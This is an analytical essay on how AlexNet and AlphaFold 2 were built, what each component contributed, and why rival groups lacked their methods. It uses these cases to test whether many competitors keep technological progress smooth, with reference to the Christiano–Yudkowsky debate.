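AlexNet replaced all these stages with a single network that learned everything from the labels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The input is simply the colour values of a square of 224 by 224 pixels, minus the average for each pixel. We can work out the number of weights in each layer from the sizes they give:

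| Layer | Contents | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 0.03 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 0.3 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 0.9 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 0.7 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 0.4 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 37.7 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 16.8 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 neurons, one per category | 4.1 |

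AlexNet has about 61 million weights, and only 4% of them are in the convolutional layers. These layers need so few because each filter reuses the same weights across the whole image. The first layer has 290,400 outputs, and each depends on 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 input values. If every output had its own weights, this layer would need about 105 million, but with shared filters it needs 34,848.

The network starts with random weights. For each batch of 128 images, the training program compares the network's predictions with the labels and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, a procedure called backpropagation. The Toronto team ran through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times, or roughly 840,000 updates to the weights.

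Training at this scale was practical partly because of the function that each neuron applied to its total input. Older networks generally used a function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Where it is flat, a change in the weights hardly affects the output, so the network learns slowly. AlexNet used rectified linear units instead:

f(x) = max(0, x)

Unlike tanh, a rectified linear unit doesn't flatten out for positive inputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. A four-layer network with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as one with tanh. In its 2012 contest slides, the team rated tanh "very bad".

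Memory was another limit, because each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes. The team split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers to save time. For example, filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the fourth took input only from the card they were on.

With 60 million weights, the network could easily memorise its training images. A label choosing one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so the labels for the whole training set supplied about 12 million bits, far fewer than the number of weights. The first of the team's two main remedies was to create altered copies of the training images. They cut a random 224-pixel square out of each 256-pixel image and sometimes mirrored it, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also varied the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting.

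The other remedy was dropout, which the same group had recently developed. During training, it switches off each neuron in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, with a new random choice for each image. Because any other neuron may be off, each one has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed.

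### What each part contributed

The team measured the effects of many of the components by comparing networks with and without them. The figures below are percentage-point reductions in error. Top-1 error counts only a system's first guess.

| Component | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards with twice as many filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling down a neuron's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
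| Letting the areas that pooling layers summarise overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging guesses over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Varying the colours of training images | over 1 | – |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | – | 1.8 |

None of these comes close to the 9.8 points by which AlexNet beat the University of Tokyo. If we add all five top-5 figures back to the winning error, we get

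16.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 1.3 + 1.8 = 22.2%

This sum treats the gains as independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, and leaves out the colour changes. Still, a single, plainer network would probably have beaten Tokyo's 26.2%, which also came from averaging several classifiers. It would have done about as well as the following year's best system without convolutional networks.

The parts without a measured score may have mattered most. Without the random crops, the network overfitted so badly that the team would have had to use a much smaller one. It also overfitted substantially without dropout. With tanh neurons, the team could not have experimented with networks of this size. These parts made it possible to train a large network, and most of the advantage over Fisher vectors seems to have come from the network's size.

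The advantage also held with more categories than the contest's 1,000. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, a similar network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

Some of the accuracy came from persistence. Krizhevsky and colleagues' top-5 error on the 2010 test images is 18.9% in the abstract on the conference's website, but 17.0% in the final paper. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), Hansen Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each network took five to six days to train, so the five in the contest entry needed about four weeks on that machine.

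The museum and Google released the 2012 source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation. According to Hsu's history of the project, Krizhevsky had written cuda-convnet, which trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, before the project began and had used it on CIFAR-10, a smaller problem. In 2011 Sutskever, a student who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky then extended the program to use several cards.

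### Two decades out of favour

The basic design goes back to the neocognitron, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual system of animals around 1980. It alternated layers that detect features with layers that tolerate small shifts in where those features appear. In 1989 LeCun trained a network of this kind with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. His best-known version, LeNet-5, followed in 1998 and had about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

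Convolutional networks already worked well enough for commercial use. According to a Computer Vision Foundation biography of LeCun, the character recognition technology he developed at Bell Labs was reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States in the early 2000s. But most vision researchers doubted that the networks would work on photographs of ordinary objects, where position, lighting and background vary far more than in images of handwritten digits.

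In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the Toronto team wrote that most vision researchers at the time thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. Many people had also concluded in the 1980s and afterwards that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights. According to the prologue, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators in about 2012 on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. A better error rate would not have answered this objection, because it was about what the paper taught its readers.

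Researchers in machine learning were wary too. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, Yoshua Bengio, who led a neural network group in Montreal, recalls that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to press his own students to work on neural networks. They feared that reviewers would reject their papers, which he says happened quite often.

A few groups carried on with help from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In 2004, Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme on how brains and machines learn to interpret what they see (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton led the programme for ten years, and LeCun was an early member. Contact with each other probably mattered to the members as much as the money, because they had few colleagues elsewhere who took the work seriously.

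The list of ILSVRC entrants supports the claim that AlexNet's method was neglected. The organisers mentioned no convolutional network when they described the leading systems of 2010 and 2011. The claim needs this support because it comes mostly from people whom AlexNet's success vindicated, and their success looks better if they were ignored first.

### Contests won before AlexNet

Convolutional networks were already winning contests outside ILSVRC. Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, had built a fast version for graphics cards that Schmidhuber later called DanNet. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), he lists four contests it won, in recognising Chinese handwriting, recognising traffic signs, tracing structures in images, and finding objects in large medical images. In *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) dates these wins to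 May 2011, August 2011, March 2012 and September 2012. Hsu places all four in 2011, but Schmidhuber's dates are more specific. Either way, all four came before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in October 2012.

The traffic sign contest has the best independent record, because its organisers published a full report. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, tested systems on German road signs of 43 kinds, using 12,630 test images, and also measured how well people did:

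| System or person | Error |
|---|---|
| Cireşan's team, group of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best individual person | 0.78% |
| Average person | 1.16% |
| LeCun's group, one convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Best other team, decision trees on hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Organisers' simple linear method on hand-designed features | 4.32% |

In the 2011 contest, the best team without convolutional networks made seven times as many mistakes as Cireşan's team. This was a much larger proportional margin than at ImageNet a year later, where Tokyo made only 1.6 times as many mistakes as AlexNet. The second-best team in 2011 also used a convolutional network, so the result did not depend on one laboratory's skill.

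Road signs are much easier to recognise than the objects in ImageNet, because they are designed to be distinctive and the organisers had already cropped them out of the surrounding scene. Even the simple linear method classified more than 95% of them correctly. A vision researcher could reasonably have doubted that success on road signs would carry over to ImageNet's photographs.

By February 2012 there was better evidence. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported records on several kinds of image:

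| Task | Categories | Cireşan's error | Best earlier result by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| Scanned Chinese characters | 3,755 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 11.2% | 18.5% |

The Chinese characters show that the method could handle a large task. Compared with ImageNet, the training set had nearly as many images (about 940,000 against 1.2 million) and nearly four times as many categories. But each image had only 48 × 48 = 2,304 input values, while AlexNet's had 150,528, or 65 times as many.

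CIFAR-10 is the closest match to ImageNet in subject, because it consists of small, ordinary photographs of things like birds and aeroplanes. About eight months before AlexNet's result, a convolutional network built by Cireşan and colleagues cut the best earlier error on CIFAR-10 by 39%. That was close to the improvement that later astonished people at ImageNet, where AlexNet's error was 37% below Tokyo's.

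The Toronto team knew this work well. Their paper compares their arrangement of two graphics cards with Cireşan's columns, which are separate networks whose predictions he averaged. It also reports an 11% error on CIFAR-10 with their own four-layer network. At least two laboratories could therefore train convolutional networks to about the same standard on small photographs, but only one of them entered ILSVRC.

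The earlier contests had small datasets but many competitors. More than 20 teams took part in the online round of the traffic sign contest. In the medical contest to find dividing cells in images of breast tissue, 129 organisations registered and 14 sent in results, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*. Only six teams entered the ILSVRC classification task that autumn.

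Speech recognition changed at about the same time. Hsu writes that Hinton's students had their first successes with graphics cards in speech rather than images. LeCun's slides date the end of the old hand-designed approach to 2011 for speech and 2012 for object recognition. Speech networks of that period were generally not convolutional, so their success is evidence for deep networks in general rather than convolutional ones in particular. It did make it harder to dismiss learned features as useful only for recognizing digits.

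Vision researchers were slow to accept even AlexNet. Hsu reports that when Krizhevsky presented it in Florence, experienced people in the audience remained unconvinced, although LeCun, who was there, called it a turning point.

### Whether it could have won earlier

Several things that AlexNet needed became available only shortly before 2012:

| Ingredient | Available from |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
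| CUDA, software for programming Nvidia's graphics cards | 2007 |
| ImageNet, with millions of labelled photographs | 2009 |
| Rectified linear units in their modern form | 2010 |
| Fast, flexible convolutional networks on graphics cards | 2011 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

Computers were too slow to train AlexNet at any date near the beginning of the list. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that a good program on a graphics card ran 50 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code on a standard processor. One AlexNet network took 10 to 12 card-days to train, so it would have taken 500 to 1,200 days on a single 2011 processor. They also estimate that processors in 2011 were more than 60,000 times as fast as those in 1991. The same training would have taken at least 80,000 years on a 1991 machine, so LeCun's networks of the 1990s had to be small.

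Graphics cards removed this obstacle gradually. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, traces convolutional networks on these cards back to 2006, with further versions in 2009 and 2010, though these early programs were less flexible. Cireşan said in Nvidia's *CUDA Spotlight* that when he began in 2008 there was no software library for convolutional networks, so he wrote all his code himself. Few vision researchers could have done that, and fewer had a reason to try, since CUDA was unproven. Many people were sceptical when Nvidia announced it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

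The other obstacle was a shortage of labelled data. In their epilogue, the Toronto team call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". The earlier lack of such a dataset can explain why the method had not won on photographs before, but not why AlexNet beat its rivals, because they all trained on the same images. Extra labels can improve every layer of a convolutional network, but not the fixed first stage of Fisher vectors. In one test, the team first trained a slightly deeper network on 15 million images from the full collection and then adapted it to the contest's categories. Its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a single network trained only on the contest's images.

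A winning network could therefore hardly have been built before the first contest in 2010. The finished AlexNet would have won that round easily, with an error rate of 17.0% on the same test against NEC's 28.2%, but nobody had dropout yet and the software was still immature. The case is much less clear for 2011. Cireşan's networks were setting records without dropout or rectified linear units, and a network a good deal worse than AlexNet could have beaten Xerox's winning 25.8%. But one team that copied most of AlexNet's design in 2013 managed only 25.2%, so a first attempt by an inexperienced team might well have failed. The Toronto and Lugano groups had the experience, and either could plausibly have won in 2011 if it had started on ImageNet a year sooner.

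If so, neglect delayed the method's success at ImageNet by only a year or two. It may also have made the jump larger. Had several groups entered convolutional networks in 2010 and 2011, their early versions might have ranked in the middle or just ahead of Xerox, and the error would have fallen in smaller steps. Instead, the first convolutional network among the contest's leading entries was already far better than every other entry. Someone who followed only ILSVRC had no warning, but the results on road signs and CIFAR-10 were public months before.

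## Where AlphaFold 2's method came from and why rivals lacked it

Convolutional networks had won several contests before AlexNet, whereas AlphaFold 2's method had won none before 2020, and the few earlier systems that resembled it had scored badly. AlphaFold 2 used much the same inputs as its rivals, but it used a single network for the tasks that other groups divided among separate programs.

### The standard route by 2018

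Related proteins usually keep nearly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. *AlphaFold 2 is here* (Outeiral, 2021) gives an example of how this can reveal which residues touch. Suppose a negatively charged residue sits next to a positively charged one, and their attraction stabilises the fold. If a mutation makes the first residue positive, the two repel, and a second mutation that makes the other residue negative makes the protein more likely to fold properly. The two positions then change together in a multiple sequence alignment, even if they are far apart along the chain. Co-evolution methods search for such pairs.

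Early attempts in the 1990s had limited success, partly because correlations spread. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together without touching. In the early 2010s several groups began to separate direct from indirect effects by fitting one statistical model, a Potts model, to all the positions at once:

P(a₁, a₂, …) ∝ exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, h describes which amino acids each position favours, and J describes which combinations each pair of positions favours. Large values of J suggest that two positions are in direct contact. A protein of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs of positions, and each pair has 441 values of J because each position can hold one of 20 amino acids or a gap. That makes about 8.8 million values to estimate, so the method needs many related sequences.

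A separate program then had to fold the chain to fit the predicted contacts, usually pairs of residues within 8 ångströms of each other. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi describes how both steps improved. For folding, groups moved from simple geometry programs to mature folding programs such as Rosetta, from David Baker's group, and I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's. In 2016, two years before DeepMind entered CASP, Jinbo Xu's academic group improved the contact predictions by running a deep convolutional network over the whole table of couplings, much as if it were an image. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi considers this the closest thing the field had to an ImageNet moment, because it was the first real success of deep learning in structure prediction.

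A few weeks before the CASP13 results, Xu posted a paper that predicted distances between residues instead of contacts. The first AlphaFold did the same, apparently independently. Xu's program kept only the most probable distance for each pair, while DeepMind's used all the probabilities to score a trial structure:

V = −Σ log[ P(dᵢⱼ) / P₀(dᵢⱼ) ]

The sum runs over pairs of residues. P(dᵢⱼ) is the predicted probability of the distance between i and j in the trial structure, and P₀(dᵢⱼ) is how common that distance is in general. If the predicted probability is 30% and the general one is 3%, that distance lowers V by log 10, or about 2.3. The program moved the residues step by step to lower V combined with a standard physical energy.

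DeepMind started with more complicated ways of assembling a structure and found only halfway through CASP13 that this simple descent was enough. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from such ideas and half from careful engineering of the network that predicted the distances.

His comparison of the methods of 2018 shows how close the first AlphaFold was to Xu's work. The last row adds AlphaFold 2:

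| Method | Main input | What the network predicts | What builds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's group | Alignment | Contacts | Separate folding program |
| Xu's group | Alignment | Distances | Separate geometry program |
| AlphaFold 1 | Alignment | Probabilities of distances | Separate descent on V |
| NEMO | Sequence or profile | Coordinates | Simulation inside the network |
| RGN | Profile | Coordinates | The network |
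| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Coordinates | The network |

AlQuraishi himself built RGN, and John Ingraham and colleagues built NEMO. Both models used at most a profile, which lists how often each amino acid occurs at each position but leaves out which positions change together. But both were end-to-end systems, so during training the error in the final structure could pass back through every step and adjust all the weights, as the error in the predicted labels did in AlexNet. The first three methods were trained only to predict contacts or distances.

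### AlphaFold 2 step by step

According to Jumper (2024), in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, DeepMind's team spent time after the first AlphaFold predicting structures without evolutionary information, to work out how to build physics into the network. The finished AlphaFold 2 again drew evolutionary information from sequence alignments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail.

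The program first searches databases for related sequences and for known structures to use as templates. It then sets up an alignment table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, and a pair table, with a cell for every pair of residues. Each cell in both tables holds a list of numbers. The part of the network that DeepMind calls the Evoformer revises these numbers in 48 successive blocks.

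Within a block, the alignment table is updated by attention, a calculation that determines how strongly each part of the input should influence each other part. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, in 2017 for translating text, where the right translation of a word may depend on a distant one. In AlphaFold 2, the influence of position j on position i within a sequence is proportional to

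exp( qᵢ · kⱼ / √c + bᵢⱼ )

The network calculates q and k, each a list of c numbers, from the alignment table, and b from the pair table. If the pair table suggests that two residues are close and b rises by 2, the influence of one on the other grows about sevenfold relative to the rest. So the network's current estimate of the structure affects how it processes the alignment.

Information also flows from the alignment to the pairs. For positions i and j, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over all the sequences. If the lists recorded only which amino acid was present, this average would show how often each combination of amino acids occurs at i and j, the starting point for older co-evolution methods. AlphaFold 2's lists can hold much more, and the network repeats the calculation in every block. As Outeiral explains it,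 a correlation suggests that positions A and B are close, which makes it likely that C and D are close too, and the network can then check the alignment for a weaker correlation between C and D.

The pair table also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. For any three residues, the distances must satisfy

|dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ| ≤ dᵢⱼ ≤ dᵢₖ + dⱼₖ

If k is 5 ångströms from i and 6 from j, then by the triangle inequality i and j are between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 2 makes this rule easy for the network to learn, rather than enforcing it directly, by updating the cell for i and j using the cells for i and k and for j and k, for every possible k. DeepMind used two such triangle updates, one based on attention and another, based on multiplication, that takes less compute.

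The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone as separate rigid triangles, one per residue, which all start at the same point. Over eight rounds it moves and rotates them using invariant point attention, a form of attention that also depends on their positions in space. DeepMind designed it so that rotating the whole protein doesn't affect the result. The triangles don't have to stay joined while they move, so the module can correct one part of the chain without first calculating how the rest must bend. Training discourages broken chains, and a standard physics program repairs the few faults that remain.

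To measure the error during training, the program compares the predicted and true positions of the atoms from the viewpoint of each residue in turn:

error = average over k and i of min( |xᵢₖ − yᵢₖ|, limit )

Here xᵢₖ is the predicted position of atom i relative to residue k, and yᵢₖ is its true position. The limit stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. A mirror image of the protein has all the right distances between atoms but a large error on this measure, which matters because real proteins have a definite handedness.

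AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network up to three times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through the network's 48 blocks give 192 intermediate structures. For one bacterial transport protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For the coronavirus protein ORF8, the network rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly its full depth.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures, and also on proteins of unknown structure. An early version of the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from real structures. The team cut the proteins into fragments and left out parts of the alignments, which made the old predictions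 hard to reproduce, so the new network had to learn more than the earlier network's answers. The new network also had to fill in amino acids that the team had hidden in the alignments, a task borrowed from language models.

### Taking parts away

DeepMind tested many of these components by training networks without them. Jumper and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, discusses the tests in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). The table combines both accounts with a remark on templates by Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*:

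| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove one large sequence database (BFD) | −0.4 GDT |
| Remove another (MGnify) | −0.7 GDT |
| Remove both databases | −6.1 GDT |
| Use only one of the two triangle updates | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Remove templates | Little, unless the alignment is shallow |
| Remove invariant point attention | Almost none, if recycling stays |
| Remove invariant point attention and recycling | Considerable loss |
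| Skip the final physical repair | None |
| Skip averaging over repeated runs | Almost none, and eight times as fast |

The result for invariant point attention surprised AlQuraishi most, because many people had expected it to be the key to the system. He also thought that removing recycling barely reduced accuracy as long as this attention remained. A reader objected that the published chart showed a clear loss, and Jumper and colleagues say that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy. Either way, the parts can partly compensate for one another's absence.

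AlphaFold 2's lead came from many improvements rather than a single trick. AlQuraishi estimated that the system contained enough new ideas for six or seven good machine learning papers. This resembles the law-of-large-numbers picture of progress, except that one group had collected all the improvements and released them together.

### How much data the design needs

Ahdritz, AlQuraishi and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, trained it from scratch, and matched the original's accuracy. They then trained more copies on random samples of the full set of roughly 132,000 protein chains, without adding predicted structures.

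Ahdritz and colleagues scored the results by lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances between nearby atoms match the true ones. A network trained on the full set reached 0.83 after 20,000 steps. One trained on 10,000 chains, less than 8% of the data, passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. One trained on only 1,000 chains still reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13. The first AlphaFold had trained on more than 100,000 chains, so they describe AlphaFold 2's design as 100 times as data-efficient.

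That figure is probably too generous. OpenFold's test proteins came from CAMEO, a continuous assessment whose targets AlQuraishi described in 2018 as often too easy, while the first AlphaFold's score came from CASP. Ahdritz and colleagues add that alignments already contain a good deal of structural information, since the early co-evolution methods worked without learning from known structures. A network with 1,000 structures and deep alignments therefore has much more information than the structures alone provide.

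The network also worked despite gaps in its training data. Proteins contain two common local shapes, spirals called helices and flat arrangements called sheets. Copies of the network trained almost entirely on proteins with one of these shapes still scored about 0.7 on ordinary proteins, although they predicted the other shape poorly.

These experiments make it unlikely that a lack of data kept rivals from matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The Protein Data Bank had held far more than 10,000 structures for years, and every group could use it. DeepMind had helped build BFD, a collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences, but released it publicly, and several other CASP teams used it.

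Training the finished design also took less computing than it is reputed to. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 hours of graphics-card time, or a day and a half on the team's 44 cards, while the full training took about 50,000 hours. The training still relied on DeepMind's earlier work. *OpenProteinSet* explains that the team used AlphaFold 2's weights to produce the predicted structures for training. The small-sample experiments did not depend on those predictions.

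### How neglected each ingredient was

Some parts of AlphaFold 2 were in use all over the field, while others were new:

| Ingredient | Earlier use | Neglected before CASP14? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignments and templates | Most CASP groups | No |
| Deep networks | Standard by 2018 | No |
| Training on a network's own confident predictions | Image recognition | Largely |
| Attention | Language models, some work on protein sequences | Partly |
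| Networks unaffected by rotation | A small, growing research area | Partly |
| End-to-end training to a structure | RGN, NEMO and a few others | Largely |
| Triangle updates and invariant point attention | None in this form | New |

Attention was already spreading, and a team at Facebook developed a network that applied it to alignments at about the same time as DeepMind, publishing it in February 2021. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on networks that handle rotations properly, and he admitted it was painful to see DeepMind get there first. Both groups had pieces of AlphaFold 2, but neither had entered CASP14 with a system that combined them.

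End-to-end training was the most neglected of the older ideas, and its results gave rivals little reason to adopt it. RGN did badly at CASP13. Its profiles contained much less information than a full alignment, and AlQuraishi later wrote that relying on so little evolutionary information may have been a strategic mistake. CASP's automatic checks rejected RGN's raw predictions because some local angles were physically impossible, so he had to pass them through Rosetta first, which altered them. Many colleagues had also objected to producing a structure directly, without searching through possible shapes.

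Protein researchers had more reason to neglect end-to-end systems than vision researchers had to neglect convolutional networks before AlexNet. Convolutional networks already held the records on road signs and small photographs by 2012, while end-to-end protein systems were losing to the standard approach in 2019. Jumper and colleagues likewise report that none of the handful of other programs that predicted coordinates directly matched the traditional pipelines. Nobody published a combination of RGN's approach with full alignments before CASP14, so we don't know whether it would have beaten the 2018 record.

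### What RoseTTAFold's builders knew

Baker's group caught up within months of CASP14, and what it had learned by then helps test the explanations for DeepMind's success. Its main source was a set of conference slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020). The slides show tables of sequences and pairs that update each other through attention, a backbone made of free rigid bodies, and a rotation-aware transformer that moves them. They also emphasize that DeepMind trained the entire system end to end. They omit the triangle updates, the error measure and the training on predicted structures.

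This was a good deal of information for a specialist. Outeiral recalls that Georgy Derevyanko, who led an early attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 2, worked out its main elements right after the conference. RoseTTAFold followed the same broad plan. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes RoseTTAFold's network as having three tracks, for sequences, pairs of residues and three-dimensional structure. But RoseTTAFold used a more complicated kind of rotation-aware transformer than AlphaFold 2 did, so Baker's group seems to have worked out the missing details itself. The group released its first paper before DeepMind published the method.

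### Four explanations for DeepMind's success

AlQuraishi attributed DeepMind's advantage mostly to people and organisation. Its researchers were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the CASP14 abstract. University groups depend on students and postdocs who leave after a few years, and they can rarely afford professional software engineers. Outeiral also credited expert engineering, along with large computing resources, and was disappointed to find no deep new insight into proteins in DeepMind's paper. AlQuraishi was more impressed by the ideas and thought clever software had made brute force unnecessary. For example, training on fragments of proteins greatly reduced the computation needed.

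OpenFold's training times support AlQuraishi on the final network, but Outeiral's argument is mainly about the designs that DeepMind must have tried and discarded, at a cost it has not published. RoseTTAFold shows that a strong university laboratory could build such a system once it had an outline. Finding that design was harder, partly because a good design could look like a failure. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold five times with the original procedure, two runs improved quickly, two stalled for a long time before improving, and one never recovered. They could not tell whether the fault lay in their code or in AlphaFold 2. A laboratory that could afford only one or two attempts might have abandoned a good design.

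Academic incentives could also have kept rivals from trying. Researchers need papers with their own names near the front, and a method that scores worse than the standard one is hard to publish, even if it might win after several more years of work. Someone who develops one part of a system has good reason to publish it separately instead of handing it to a team of 18. DeepMind could wait until all the parts worked together. RoseTTAFold's quick development fits this explanation well. After CASP14, building an end-to-end system was no longer so risky, and a group that did it quickly could expect a prominent paper.

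Secrecy explains the 2018 result better than the 2020 one. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi complains that groups guarded their discoveries until each contest was over, so the field shared what it knew only once every two years, while machine learning researchers typically shared results within months. The delay is probably why nobody had yet combined Xu's distances with Zhang's folding program. But pooling what the CASP groups had in 2020 would probably not have produced AlphaFold 2, because several of its parts existed only at DeepMind. By then DeepMind's own secrecy mattered most, since a rival caught up as soon as DeepMind revealed even an outline of its method.

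AlQuraishi criticized the drug companies most harshly. They employed hundreds of thousands of people, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public one for certain families of proteins, but they had spent almost nothing on methods for predicting structures. He compared this to a drug company winning ImageNet because no technology company had bothered to work on image recognition. If several drug companies had run teams like DeepMind's, the best score might well have risen in smaller steps. Few of CASP's many competitors could pay for a large team of engineers.

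The companies may have had sound commercial reasons, though. Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi himself wrote that better predictions would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes at later stages. RoseTTAFold shows that a university group could follow AlphaFold 2 without the companies' money, but that group did not get there first, so it remains unclear whether the companies' absence mattered.

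### How far behind the others were

AlQuraishi objects to using RoseTTAFold to measure the gap, which would make it less than a year, because Baker's group already had AlphaFold 2 as an example. He prefers to look at the group's progress between CASP13 and CASP14, though that also owed a lot to DeepMind. In that period the group replaced Rosetta with trRosetta, a system much like the first AlphaFold.

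Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi guessed that universities would have needed ten years to produce AlphaFold 2, while a friend said two. After reading the full method, he settled on at least five or six years. One of the estimates based on CASP scores is similar, with AlphaFold 2 about five years ahead of the field without DeepMind, but it also uses his figures.

He also suggested that if the same research had taken ten years instead of DeepMind's four, several laboratories would probably have published the ideas one at a time, along with others that DeepMind never thought of. Scores at CASP could then have risen gradually as each idea spread between groups.

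## Deciding what counts as the field

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 both won with approaches that few other groups were using, on problems that many groups were trying to solve. Such a win fits the few-competitors hypothesis if the "field" is the groups using the same approach, but counts against it if the field is all the groups working on the problem. The second definition is better, because a forecaster can count the groups working on a problem before anyone knows which approach will win.

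### Crowded problems and crowded approaches

The table sorts the two cases by both kinds of crowding and adds a few others for comparison.

| | Few groups use the approach | Many groups use the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Few groups work on the problem | AlphaGo; AlexNet, if only ILSVRC entrants count | Impossible |
| Many groups work on the problem | AlphaFold 2; AlexNet, if everyone in image recognition counts | ILSVRC from 2013; protein complexes at CASP15 |

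One cell is impossible because a crowded approach is one that many groups use on the task in question.

AlphaFold 2 clearly belongs in the bottom row, since about 70 laboratories predicted the structures of single proteins at CASP14. Its column depends on how finely we describe the approach. If the approach is "deep learning", it was crowded, because deep networks were standard at CASP by 2018. If it is a single network trained end to end to turn alignments into coordinates, DeepMind was apparently alone. The finer description is fair only if we describe the other groups' methods in as much detail. If every group were alone at that level of detail, DeepMind's being alone would not distinguish it. But many of the other groups still shared an approach, because they predicted distances and left the folding to a separate program.

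In ImageNet 2012, only AlexNet's team, one of six, used a convolutional network. The number of teams using that approach is therefore easier to settle than the size of the field, which depends on whether we count only the entrants or also other vision researchers.

### What a neglected winner shows

Someone defending the hypothesis can argue that competition smooths progress because rivals use up the easy gains, but only in the approaches they are working on. By 2012 Fisher vectors seem to have had few easy gains left, since the best teams using them were nearly tied. Convolutional networks still had many left, and once most teams used them, the winning margin almost disappeared within three years.

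This is good evidence that sharing an approach keeps leads small, but much weaker evidence that it keeps jumps small. Large jumps occurred in ILSVRC's localisation task in 2015 and in protein complexes at CASP15, when many groups in each shared an approach. So even if we count only the groups that share an approach, large jumps still happen in crowded fields.

The case against the defence is that it makes the hypothesis useless for forecasting progress on tasks, which is what Christiano wanted it for. A forecaster in 2018 could count the laboratories at CASP but had no way of knowing that end-to-end training would win, and so could not have used a hypothesis that applies only to the winning approach until the contest was over.

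The defence is also close to a tautology. A team that wins by a wide margin nearly always has something its rivals lack, because the margin would have been small if many of them had used the same approach equally well. Finding that few others used the winner's approach therefore adds little to the fact that it won easily. We would expect the same finding if jumps came from new ideas and the number of competitors didn't matter. The finding is compatible with the hypothesis but gives it almost no support over that alternative.

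### The argument about redrawing the field

A commenter on the November 2021 conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky summarised Christiano's model as predicting big jumps where few people work and smooth progress where many do. The commenter objected that the model's predictions depend heavily on where we draw the boundary of the field.

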